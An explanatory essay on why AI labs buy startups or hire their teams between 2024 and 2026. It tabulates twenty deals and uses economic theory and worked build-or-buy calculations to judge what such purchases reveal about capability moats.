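# Why AI Labs Buy Companies and Teams, and What the Purchases Say About Capability Moats

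## What AI labs have bought and the forms the deals take

Frontier labs are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm (formerly xAI). Since 2024, these labs and the large technology companies that fund and supply them have bought startups outright, hired away startups' founders and engineers, and licensed startups' technology. One purchase cost $60 billion, while others brought in fewer than ten people. Commentators often treat the deals as evidence about capability moats, meaning lasting obstacles that stop rivals from matching what a lab's models can do. What a deal shows about moats depends on what the buyer acquired.

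A lab makes a model by training it. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and computers adjust them again and again until the model predicts its training data well. Most of that data is text, cut into short pieces known as tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

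training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a total amount of computation, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Labs also need the same kinds of chips to run the finished model for users, so their computing bills cover much more than training.

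### Three forms of deal

In a full acquisition, the buyer purchases the startup's shares or all of its assets and pays the owners in cash, its own shares, or both. The parties sign an agreement first and close the deal after regulators give any required approvals. OpenAI's purchase of Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code, still needed those approvals when Hsiao (2026) reported it in November in *OpenAI moves deeper into software infrastructure with Pierre acquisition plan*. At closing, the buyer gets the staff (who remain free to resign), the code, patents and other intellectual property, the customer contracts, and the company itself, which becomes a subsidiary or merges into the buyer.

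The new owner then decides whether to keep the product going. According to the blog essay *Why Pay Hundreds of Millions for Open Source*, Anthropic kept Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, under its existing open-source licence but shut down the hosted service of Stainless. Stainless is a startup whose software generates the code libraries that developers use to connect their programs to an AI model or another online service.

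An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, describes the mechanics as identical to those of any other acquisition. The buyer still receives the intellectual property, customers and products, but has less use for them, and customers may have to look for another supplier. Anthropic's purchase of Vercept, a nine-person Seattle startup that built AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer), is an example. Calling a deal an acquihire requires a judgement about the buyer's motive, which is sometimes unclear. Anthropic reportedly paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a biotech firm with six employees. That is about $67 million per employee, but the price alone doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the employees or what they had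 built.

A reverse acquihire leaves the startup legally separate. It usually runs as follows:

1. The startup grants the buyer a non-exclusive licence, which lets the buyer use its technology and leaves the startup free to license the same technology to others. The fee often goes to pay off the startup's investors.
2. The founders and leading engineers resign, and the buyer hires them at once.
3. The buyer often pays a further sum for the startup's promise not to sue over the loss of its staff.
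4. The startup carries on under its own name, in a much reduced form.

In some deals, the buyer hires the people it wants and licenses the startup's intellectual property, while the startup keeps ownership of that property, its customers and its remaining staff. Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI closely followed this pattern. Inflection's founders and 70 of its employees left for Microsoft. American Action Forum reports that Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for an agreement not to sue. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

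Reverse acquihires, in which a buyer licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff, vary in form. In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, a supplier of labelled training data, and hired its chief executive. Sometimes a second buyer acquires what remains of the startup. OpenAI had tried to buy Windsurf, the maker of an AI code editor, for roughly $3 billion in 2025, but its exclusive negotiating period expired. Google then licensed the technology and hired key staff, and another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company within days. Reverse acquihires also tend not to trigger the advance notice that US law requires for mergers, because the buyer does not take control of the startup.

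### Twenty deals, 2024 to 2026

The table groups a selection of deals by what the target mainly supplied. Prices marked "disclosed" were announced by the buyer, and those marked "reported" come from the press or another third party. A dash means no reliable figure exists. Nvidia, a chipmaker, is included for comparison. The table leaves out many small purchases, as well as investments that bring neither staff nor a licence, such as Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly $74 billion on paper.

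| Category | Date | Buyer | Target | Form | Price | What the buyer sought or got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core model training | Mar 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection AI | Reverse acquihire | $650m, reported | Founders, 70 staff, licence to models |
| Core model training | Jun 2024 | Amazon | Adept AI | Reverse acquihire | – | Founders and about two-thirds of staff, licence |
| Core model training | Aug 2024 | Google | Character.AI | Reverse acquihire | About $2.7bn, reported | Founders, some researchers, licence to models |
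| Core model training | Jun 2025 | Meta | Scale AI | Reverse acquihire with 49% stake | About $14.3bn, reported | Chief executive, some staff, share of a training-data supplier |
| Developer tools | Jul 2025 | Google | Windsurf | Reverse acquihire | About $2.4bn, reported | Leaders, some engineers, licence to a code editor |
| Developer tools | Dec 2025 | Anthropic | Bun | Full acquisition | – | JavaScript toolkit and its team |
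| Developer tools | Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Astral | Full acquisition | – | Widely used Python tools and their team |
| Developer tools | Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Full acquisition | – | Security testing for AI systems |
| Developer tools | May 2026 | Anthropic | Stainless | Full acquisition | Over $300m, reported | Generator of code libraries, 49 staff |
| Developer tools | Aug 2026 (closed) | SpaceX | Cursor | Full acquisition | $60bn, reported | AI code editor and its users |
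| Developer tools | Sep 2026 (announced) | Nvidia | Hugging Face | Full acquisition | $12.93bn, disclosed | Platform for sharing AI models |
| Developer tools | Nov 2026 (announced) | OpenAI | Pierre | Full acquisition | – | Tools for storing and reviewing code |
| Applications | May 2025 | OpenAI | io | Full acquisition | About $6.5bn in stock, reported | Team designing consumer devices |
| Applications | Dec 2025 | Meta | Manus | Full acquisition, later reversed | About $2bn, reported | General-purpose AI agent |
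| Applications | Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Vercept | Acquihire | – | Nine-person agent team |
| Applications | Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Odessia | Full acquisition | – | Travel startup |
| Deployment services | Jul 2026 (announced) | OpenAI | Northslope | Full acquisition | – | Specialists in putting AI to work in companies |
| Deployment services | Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Opaque | Full acquisition | – | Protection for sensitive data that AI systems use |
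| Chips | Dec 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | Reverse acquihire | About $20bn, reported | Leaders, licence to chips for running models |
| Science | Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Coefficient Bio | Full acquisition | $400m in stock, reported | Six-person biotech firm |

Only one of these prices is labelled "disclosed". The figures for Character.AI, Scale AI, Windsurf, io and Groq come from press reports at the time of the deals, and those for Stainless and Coefficient Bio come from *Why Pay Hundreds of Millions for Open Source*. Nine of the twenty deals have no reliable price. Totals are therefore rough and lean towards large deals, which attract more reporting.

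Developer tools make up the biggest group, with eight deals. Most of them relate to coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a model writes and tests software for a user. Orrick's *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* (2025), a notice from the law firm that advised Anthropic, describes Bun as combining four tools that programmers usually obtain separately: a runtime, which executes the code; a package manager, which fetches other people's code; a bundler, which packs the result for delivery; and a test runner. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that this may have been Anthropic's first acquisition.

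In several of these cases, the lab already relied on what it bought. Claude Code's installer ran on Bun, and Anthropic had used Stainless since the first days of its API. When OpenAI announced the Pierre deal, it said that anyone who had browsed files or reviewed a change in the Codex app had already used Pierre's software. In such deals the lab gains control of a component and the people who maintain it, but its product already included the component, which matters for any claim that the purchase added to what the lab could do.

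SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor is by far the largest of these deals. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reported in August that it had closed. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is the next largest. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described it as part of Nvidia's wider push into the software and tools that AI developers use.

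The four deals under core model training are all reverse acquihires made between March 2024 and June 2025, the first half of the period. Later purchases in the table are less directly related to model training. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) reports that Northslope, which helps businesses adopt AI, was the second company OpenAI's deployment arm had bought since May. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that Opaque's technology lets AI systems work with sensitive data while the hardware protects it. According to *OpenAI acquires Odessia, a travel startup built with AI agents* (Kervin, 2026), Odessia is a travel company that used AI agents in its own operations, from customer support to legal work.

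Some of these classifications are arguable. Opaque could count as security software, and io designs physical devices, so "applications" fits it only loosely. Moving either company to another category would not change the overall pattern. The shift away from core model training is less certain, because a different selection of twenty deals might show a weaker shift.

### Manus and Decart

Meta's purchase of Manus closed but was later reversed. Manus has its headquarters in Singapore, but its agent came from a Chinese company, Butterfly Effect, and that connection allowed Beijing to intervene. Meta bought the startup at the end of December 2025. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine the deal under the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced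 that China's security review of foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and that the parties had to unwind it, as China Daily reported in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

Separating the two companies took months. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to wind down their use of the product, while Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again. It told some users that in late August it would delete everything they had created with the agent since Meta bought the company on December 29. They could back up their data beforehand and restore it afterwards. China ordered the reversal on national security grounds, according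 to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Meta maintained that the deal had complied with the law.

Meta ended up without Manus. The founders were back in charge of the company by September, but its ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentioned discussions that could make the Chinese technology group Tencent the largest shareholder.

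Anthropic's talks with Decart never produced a deal. Decart, an Israeli startup, makes software that lowers the cost of training and running models by getting more work out of the same chips. It also builds models that generate video. In August 2026, the press reported that Anthropic was negotiating to buy it for about $6 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn*, noted that this would be Anthropic's largest purchase by far, after at least four smaller ones that year, and that the price was about 50% above investors' May valuation of Decart. Decart's owners had turned down a higher offer from Nvidia because they preferred Anthropic's shares ahead of its expected stock-market listing.

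Anthropic withdrew from talks to buy Decart in September, after examining its books and technology. Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, added that Anthropic might still become a customer of Decart or an investor in it. Decart is therefore not one of Anthropic's purchases, although the talks are evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to consider.

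### Acquisitions beside the computing bill

Labs' spending on computing suggests that they don't compete mainly by buying companies, despite the number of deals. Anthropic's accounts allow the clearest comparison. In a November 2026 amendment to its IPO filing, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) treated the sum as essentially a computing bill. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

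Anthropic's two purchases with reported prices, Stainless and Coefficient Bio, total about $700 million, less than 0.1% of its $895.4 billion in AI commitments. This comparison is unfair because it sets one year's purchases against payments spread over decades. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total carries conditions or rights of termination and that some payments run to 2045, which makes a better comparison possible.

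If Anthropic pays none of the conditional part and spreads the remaining $681.6 billion evenly over the 19 years from 2027 to 2045, its computing bill will be about $36 billion a year. The two purchases equal about 2% of that. Actual payments will probably be larger in the earlier years, which would make the share even smaller. The prices of Bun, Vercept and Opaque are unknown, but they would have to be in the billions of dollars to change the result. Buying Decart for another $6 billion would have raised the share to nearly a fifth of a year's computing bill, on this deliberately low estimate of the bill.

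Labs also secure most of their computing without buying companies. Fortune reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on chips and cloud services from Amazon, which is also one of its large investors. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined an Anthropic funding round in 2026, and Anthropic said these relationships would help it expand its computing reliably.

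The eleven priced deals in the table total about $122 billion, less than a seventh of Anthropic's computing commitments alone. SpaceX is the exception, because its $60 billion purchase of Cursor makes up about half of that total and would be a major investment for any company. Anthropic's ratio of acquisitions to computing therefore does not represent every buyer.

AI labs still mostly build their models in-house, as OpenAI does with GPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. In none of the twenty deals did a lab buy a rival's leading model to use as its own. The closest case is Microsoft's licence to Inflection's models. Companies have occasionally bought whole labs. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and SpaceX absorbed xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. Researchers who arrive through a reverse acquihire may also go on to train the buyer's next model, which blurs the line between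 building and buying. But since 2025, labs have usually bought something to go with the model, such as the tools it uses, the product that delivers it to users or the specialists who install it for customers.

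## What a purchase can and cannot show about a moat

In AI, people use "moat" for two different obstacles. The first keeps newcomers from reaching the frontier, because training a competitive model takes chips, money, data and experienced researchers that few companies can get. The second keeps other frontier labs from catching up with the leader. The frontier can be very hard to enter even while the labs already there keep overtaking one another.

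Economists have long drawn a similar distinction. Porter observed in *The Structure Within Industries and Companies' Performance* that theorists had mostly treated the firms in an industry as alike except in size, with the same barriers protecting them all from newcomers. Such barriers can explain why all the firms in an industry do well, but not why one does better than the rest. *From Entry Barriers to Mobility Barriers* (Caves and Porter, 1977) extended the idea of barriers to obstacles that stop firms already in an industry from moving into a stronger position within it.

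In the case of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Britain's competition authority found that Inflection was unlikely to become a significant competitor on its own. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) reports that Inflection's chatbot had stopped gaining users and that the company had limited means of raising the capital to keep developing its model. These difficulties are evidence of a barrier to entry and suggest that Inflection had no moat of its own, but they don't show that Microsoft was ahead of Google.

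Either kind of moat has to last. The investor Warren Buffett, who popularised the term, wrote in a 2007 shareholder letter that a moat needing constant rebuilding "will eventually be no moat at all". In the same passage, reproduced in Value Research's *Buffett's Commandments*, he also ruled out businesses that depend on one star. He argued that a medical partnership led by the area's best brain surgeon loses its moat when the surgeon leaves, whereas the Mayo Clinic's moat doesn't depend on who runs it. By that standard, a lab has no moat if it must win back its lead with every new model, and a buyer can't count on keeping the moat of a startup whose value lies in a few researchers.

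### Why companies buy what they could build

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if markets can already coordinate production. The answer was that using a market costs something. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate contracts, and a long contract can't spell out everything the buyer will later want. Employing people avoids much of this, because employees agree to follow instructions within limits. But managing work inside a firm also costs something, and managers may make more mistakes as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until one more task costs as much to organise inside as to obtain from outside. For a takeover, Coase's condition is:

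buyer's cost of organising the target's work − target's own cost of organising it ≤ cost of trading with the target

A purchase alone does not show that the acquired company has a moat. A lab can sensibly buy a supplier that anyone could copy, if managing the supplier costs less than repeatedly bargaining with it.

*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains that simple contracts work well for generic goods but badly for specific assets, which lose value if moved to another use or customer. Once a supplier and a customer have fitted their work together, neither can easily leave, and any large, unforeseen change gives each a reason to press for better terms. If one company owns both, a manager can settle the dispute. Anthropic's purchase of Bun partly fits this account, since Claude Code's installer already ran on Bun. But Bun was open-source software with other users, so Anthropic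 depended on Bun more than Bun depended on Anthropic.

Williamson also explained why an acquisition can damage what the buyer paid for. If buyers could reliably let the acquired team work as before and step in only when coordination brought a gain, merging would never make anyone worse off, and the whole economy would end up in one firm. But nobody can enforce the promises this would require. The buyer controls the accounts and can move profits away from the team, while the team has less reason to look after assets it no longer owns, and neglect comes to light late. As a result, the team loses some of the strong incentives it had as an independent startup.

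For these reasons, some management scholars treat acquisition as a last resort. In Capron and Mitchell's decision tree, as summarised by strategy+business, a company should build if it already has suitable resources that are better than its competitors'. Otherwise, it should sign a contract if it can easily trade for what it needs, or form an alliance if it has to work closely with the supplier. It should buy only if none of these options fits and it can absorb the supplier. A reverse acquihire combines a licensing contract with hiring. The hiring suggests that the licence alone would not have given the buyer everything it wanted, perhaps because some know-how exists only in people's heads.

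### What time and price do to an advantage

Some assets take time to build, however much a company spends. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compared know-how to water in a bathtub, with research spending flowing in through the tap and outdated know-how leaking away. A company can raise its spending immediately, but its know-how builds up only over time. Spending twice as much on research for half as long usually produces less know-how, an effect they call time compression diseconomies. In their illustration, an English lord tells an American visitor that a fine lawn needs good soil, seed, watering and mowing, kept up for five centuries.

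Buying a company that already has the asset may avoid the wait, but this works less well for customers' trust or a reputation for quality, which a company has to earn. Dierickx and Cool argue that an asset companies can freely trade gives none of them a lasting advantage. They add that staying ahead is extremely hard when know-how is expensive to build quickly and soon goes out of date.

The price of a deal can also cancel out the buyer's gain. In *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986), Barney argued that in a perfect market a resource costs about as much as it will earn for its buyer. Suppose a startup's software would be worth $500 million to each of three labs. They bid against one another until the price approaches $500 million, and the winner gains almost nothing, however good the software is. Barney made an exception for buyers that judge the resource's future value better than others, most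 plausibly because they understand their own skills and needs. A lab that has used a supplier's product for years, as Anthropic had with Stainless, may have such knowledge.

A later paper on bargaining, also called *Strategic factor markets*, adds a case in which everyone has the same expectations. If the software is worth $500 million to most labs but $800 million to one lab whose products it fits unusually well, that lab can win at a little over $500 million and keep most of the difference. Its gain then comes from combining the software with its own products, so the startup need not have had a moat.

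Combinations are also central to Teece's work on complementary assets, the things a company needs to make money from a technology, such as a sales force or a repair network. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* describes the case of EMI, the British company that invented the CAT scanner. EMI entered the US market in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. General Electric and Technicare could copy the scanner's essential features, and they already had the marketing, training and servicing that hospitals needed. Teece concluded that when rivals can copy a technology easily, much of the profit goes to whoever controls the specialised assets around it. An innovator in that position should own the most critical of those assets.

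A lab may buy developer tools or a sales organisation because rivals can match its model. If so, the purchase suggests that the model has no moat. The inference isn't certain, because Teece thought that well-protected innovators would sometimes buy specialised assets to avoid risky contracts. But those innovators could take their time, so a hurried purchase is better evidence of a weak moat than a purchase alone.

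### A worked build-or-buy calculation

Suppose that a lab needs a product. Building it costs $100 million and takes 18 months. Buying a startup that has one costs $400 million and takes 3 months, including the time needed to connect the two companies' software. Each month without the product costs the lab m million dollars in lost profit. In millions of dollars, the total costs are:

build: 100 + 18m

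buy: 400 + 3m

If each month without the product costs the lab m million dollars, buying costs 400 + 3m and building costs 100 + 18m, so buying is cheaper when m exceeds 20. The lab pays an extra $300 million to have the product 15 months sooner, or $20 million for each month saved.

A purchase at four times the cost of building can therefore make sense even if any competent company could copy the product in a year and a half. Such a deal shows that the lab valued each month saved at $20 million or more, provided it estimated the costs correctly and had no other options.

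It might have had one. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* presents a formal model in which faster development costs more. Suppose a rushed project would take 9 months and cost $250 million, which is half the time of the slow project and more than double the price. Its total cost is 250 + 9m. The slow project is now cheapest when m is below about 17, the rushed project when m is between about 17 and 25, and the purchase only when m is above 25.

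AI may change the calculation by making software cheaper and faster to build. The table leaves out the rushed project and keeps the startup's price at $400 million.

| Building the product | Buying wins when m exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100m and 18 months | 20 |
| $50m and 9 months | about 58 |
| $25m and 4.5 months | 250 |
| Under $100m and 3 months or less | Never |

Startups' prices would probably fall, however. At m = 30, the most the lab should pay for the startup is $550 million in the original case, but only $230 million if AI halves the cost and time of building. Owners who accept less may still find a buyer, so cheaper software could lower prices without reducing the number of deals.

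AI could also make delay more expensive, because rivals would improve their products faster too. If m doubled from 30 to 60 while building became twice as cheap and fast, the lab's ceiling would be $410 million, and it would again pay $400 million. Coase made a similar point about the telephone, which lowered both the cost of managing a firm and the cost of using the market, so its effect on firm size depended on which cost fell more.

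Coding agents speed up some kinds of building, but they do little to shorten the time a company needs to win customers' trust or get a medical product approved. If AI makes code much easier to write, labs should pay less for code they could reproduce and relatively more for customers, data and people.

### From "the lab bought it" to "it had a moat"

The argument that a purchase proves the target had a moat needs four premises:

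1. The lab paid more than it would have cost to build the same thing.
2. A lab pays such a premium only if it can't build the thing in time.
3. If this lab can't build it in time, neither can anyone else.
4. What stops everyone now will go on stopping them.

The premium is hard to establish because outsiders rarely know what building would have cost, and the announced price can overstate what the buyer gave up when it pays in shares. OpenAI paid for io in shares, as Anthropic did for Coefficient Bio. Suppose the $400 million in the example is paid in shares priced 50% above their real worth. The true cost is then about $267 million, and buying is the better choice once m exceeds about 11 instead of 20. This discount exists only if the lab could not have sold the same shares to investors for $400 million and spent the cash on building. Sellers sometimes prefer a lab's shares to a higher offer,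 as Decart's owners did.

A lab may also pay a premium by mistake. When several bidders estimate a startup's value, the one with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is the most likely to be too high. Or the lab may want only the staff, in which case the cost of rebuilding the product is irrelevant.

If one lab would struggle to build a substitute for a startup's product, that doesn't show that every lab would. Its engineers may be busy with a new model, or it may have built its own product around the startup's software, which would make switching difficult. A rival without these constraints might build a substitute easily.

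The last premise is wrong because a head start is not necessarily a moat. In the worked example, the startup is about 18 months ahead of a lab that starts now. That lead could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and still disappear. Better evidence of a moat would be that well-funded rivals had tried and failed to copy the product, or that customers had stayed after the price rose.

Looking at many deals together can also mislead, because it leaves out the tools labs built themselves. Suppose labs need 100 new tools, build 90 and buy companies to get the other 10. The 10 purchases make news, but the 90 internal projects leave no deal to count, and many never get a public name. Someone who looked only at the purchases would conclude that labs can't build tools, even though they built nine out of ten. Abandoned negotiations are also easy to miss, since most never become as public as Anthropic's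 talks with Decart. Estimating how often labs need to buy would require a list of everything they considered building.

### Predictions that can fail

Analysts could also account for any deal after the fact by picking one of the four explanations for labs' purchases: technology, customers, people, or keeping assets from rivals. Williamson recalls that economists once distrusted talk of transaction costs for a similar reason, because someone could always find a cost to explain whatever had happened. Each explanation therefore needs predictions that a deal could contradict.

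| What to check | Technology | Customers | People | Keeping assets from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer keeps or shuts down | Puts the technology into its own products within months | Keeps the product and customer accounts going | May close the product and move the team to other work | Closes the product or reserves it for itself |
| Who stays | Engineers who understand the technology, at least until they have passed on their knowledge | Sales and support staff | Founders and leading researchers, with pay that rewards staying | Few need to stay, and those who do may get little important work |
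| What the price follows | Cost and months of building saved | Revenue, users and growth | Number and seniority of staff | Harm to rivals, or what a rival would have bid |
| Type of licence, if any | Non-exclusive is enough | A licence alone is not enough | Minor part of the deal | Exclusive |
| Rivals' access | Can continue | Continues where it brings in revenue | Can continue, perhaps with worse support | Ends or gets worse |

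One row is rarely enough to explain a purchase. A buyer that closes a product may have wanted the team, wanted to take the product away from rivals, or moved the technology into its own software. Headcount is also a crude guide to price. Anthropic reportedly paid roughly ten times as much per employee for Coefficient Bio as for Stainless, but differences in seniority could explain part of that gap.

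Departures after an acquisition should be compared with how often acquired staff usually leave. Caminade and colleagues cite research finding that staff who arrive through acquihires leave at much higher rates than other employees, and that the most senior and educated are the most likely to leave. A founder's exit after two years therefore doesn't show that the buyer never wanted the founder. Stronger evidence that the buyer wasn't after the people would be that it gave key staff minor work and no reason to stay.

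The type of licence can mislead too. A non-exclusive licence suggests that the buyer did not want to keep the technology from rivals. But if the buyer also hires everyone who can maintain the technology, rivals may be left with a legal right to something that soon stops being useful. An assessment of the deal therefore has to consider both the licence and the service that rivals receive afterwards.

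## The view that labs buy technology to save time

A lab may buy technology it could have built, because its own version would arrive too late to be much use. This explanation is most convincing where extra money does little to speed up development. Computer chips are a good example, because a new design must be engineered, manufactured and tested before anyone can sell it.

### Groq's chips

Nvidia's December 2025 deal with the chip designer Groq fits the time-saving view best. Nvidia reportedly paid about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders. Most labs use Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) to train and run their models. Groq's chips only run models, but they do so very quickly.

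A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory (in some designs, only a selected part of them). Reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets a limit on speed:

maximum tokens per second for one user ≈ memory speed ÷ size of the model in memory

Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, keeps the parameters in separate memory chips beside the processor and can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so one H100 can generate at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. Operators can serve many users with each pass through the parameters, but this doesn't speed up anyone's answer. Splitting the model across several GPUs makes answers arrive sooner, although the GPUs lose time exchanging data.

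Groq put the memory on the processor itself. Its first chip could read about 80,000 gigabytes per second, roughly 24 times as fast as the H100, but held only 0.23 gigabytes. The same model would need more than 300 of these chips. To coordinate them, Groq's software plans every movement of data in advance, so that no chip has to wait for data that arrives unpredictably.

The extra speed matters most for agents, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before finishing a task. Writing 50,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes at 48 tokens per second, but less than two minutes at 500. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff in an email reported by CNBC that the company planned to integrate Groq's low-latency processors into its own data-centre systems.

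Nvidia could probably have designed a similar chip, but by the time of the deal Groq, founded in 2016, had spent nine years on its chip and the software that schedules it. Nvidia paid almost three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier. The years saved could explain the premium, but so could the removal of a competitor.

A buyer that only wants to save time can accept a non-exclusive licence like the one Groq gave Nvidia, though the lack of exclusivity would be a serious problem if the deal were meant to give Nvidia a moat. Such a buyer does need people who can explain why the design works as it does, and Nvidia hired Ross and other senior staff as part of the deal.

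### Paying for Bun, which was free

Anthropic was already using Bun's software for free when it bought the company in December 2025. Bun can pack a JavaScript program and everything the program needs into a single file, and Anthropic had adopted it for Claude Code that July (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*). By December, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code's $1B ARR*, millions of users were receiving Claude Code as a Bun file, and the product's revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

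That is about $83 million a month. A fault in Bun that took weeks to fix could therefore have cost Anthropic a great deal, even though Bun earned no revenue, according to its founder, Jarred Sumner. When he announced the deal, Sumner stressed that Claude Code's stability and performance depended on Bun.

Bun's open-source licence allowed Anthropic to copy the code and maintain its own version. But Anthropic's engineers would then have had to learn a large program and keep merging in improvements from Bun's developers, who would have continued to set their own priorities. Bun was also a startup without revenue, so it would eventually have needed something to sell or a buyer, and either could have changed what its developers worked on.

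Buying Bun gave Anthropic the right to decide which bugs the Bun developers fix first and when they release new versions. A support contract might have provided some of this more cheaply, but it would not have stopped Bun from changing direction or being sold to someone else. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's product chief, gave a reason that had more to do with hiring. SiliconANGLE quoted him praising Bun's "technical excellence" and speaking of bringing its team into Anthropic.

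OpenAI gave similar reasons for buying Astral, which makes free tools for the Python programming language. OpenAI said it planned to keep supporting the tools, and that Astral's tools and engineering expertise would speed up its work on Codex. In both deals, the lab paid for influence over software that its rivals can still use.

### Opaque and Decart

Opaque, which Anthropic bought in October 2026, deals with a gap in ordinary encryption. Companies routinely encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and an intruder or a dishonest administrator could then read it.

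Opaque's software lets companies run AI systems on sensitive data inside a protected area of memory that other software on the machine can't read. Some processors can set aside such an area and produce a signed statement of which program is running there. A customer's system checks the statement and releases the key to the data only if the program is the expected one.

This protection is most useful to organisations such as banks and hospitals, which would take a risk by giving an agent access to their records. The hardware is available to any lab, so Anthropic could have written software for it, but security software also needs outside inspection and use before customers trust it. The argument that the purchase saved time is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no reliable figure for the price.

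Decart's methods for getting more work out of each chip would have affected Anthropic's largest cost. Chips are idle part of the time while they wait for data from memory or other chips. Engineers can reduce the waiting by combining several steps into one, so intermediate results don't travel to memory and back, or by sending data while other calculations run.

A small improvement in chip efficiency would save a lab a lot of money. If a lab gets 40% of the theoretical speed of its chips and better software raises this to 44%, it can do the same work with about 9% fewer chips. Across Anthropic's whole computing bill, at the deliberately low estimate of $36 billion a year, this would save about $3.3 billion a year. The savings would cover Decart's reported price of $6 billion in about 22 months.

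Buying Decart would have saved Anthropic money only until Anthropic could have made the same improvements itself. If its own engineers would have found them within a year, the purchase would have brought forward about $3.3 billion of savings, far less than the price, though the price also covered Decart's staff and its video models. In October, the month after it withdrew from the talks, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its Claude models could "micro-optimize complex programs" without supervision, which is close to what Decart's engineers do. Anthropic did not connect this to the Decart talks, but a lab with such models would have reason to expect to find the improvements soon without buying a company.

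Anthropic might become a Decart customer instead of buying the company. If it can get most of the benefit through a contract, its need for the technology doesn't by itself explain a purchase.

### OpenAI builds Pando and buys Pierre

In the first week of November 2026, OpenAI announced both a code-storage system it had built and the purchase of a company that makes one. Both concern Git, a free program that records every change to code. Programmers work on separate copies called branches, send their changes to a shared server (a push), download other people's changes (a fetch) and then merge the branches.

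Coding agents strain this arrangement because one engineer can now have several changes under way at once, and each push triggers automatic tests that fetch the code again. From late 2025, OpenAI's system could not keep up. *OpenAI Pando* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's account, reports that fetches and pushes slowed, merges failed and reliability fell below 90% at one point.

OpenAI (2026) presented Pando, its replacement, on November 2. Many Git servers put all the changes to a repository (a project's store of code and history) into a single order, so pushes to unrelated branches delay one another. Pando keeps a strict order only within each branch. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *This Week in Source Control* that someone who reads several branches may therefore see them as they stood at slightly different moments. Pando also saves work on downloads by storing the file that arrived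 with a push and sending it to everyone who needs it, rather than preparing a new file for each user. According to OpenAI, the typical push now takes nearly 80% less time.

According to Park, one engineer designed Pando, a team of agents wrote it, and it went from design to daily use in ten weeks. OpenNET's *Компания OpenAI представила Pando* (2026) adds that the agents used formal verification, in which a computer checks mathematically that a design behaves as intended.

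On November 4, two days after presenting Pando, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre. The Codex app already used two of Pierre's open-source libraries: Trees, which displays a project's files, and Diffs, which shows what has changed in them. Both will stay open source. OpenAI could have kept using them for free if it had wanted nothing else from Pierre.

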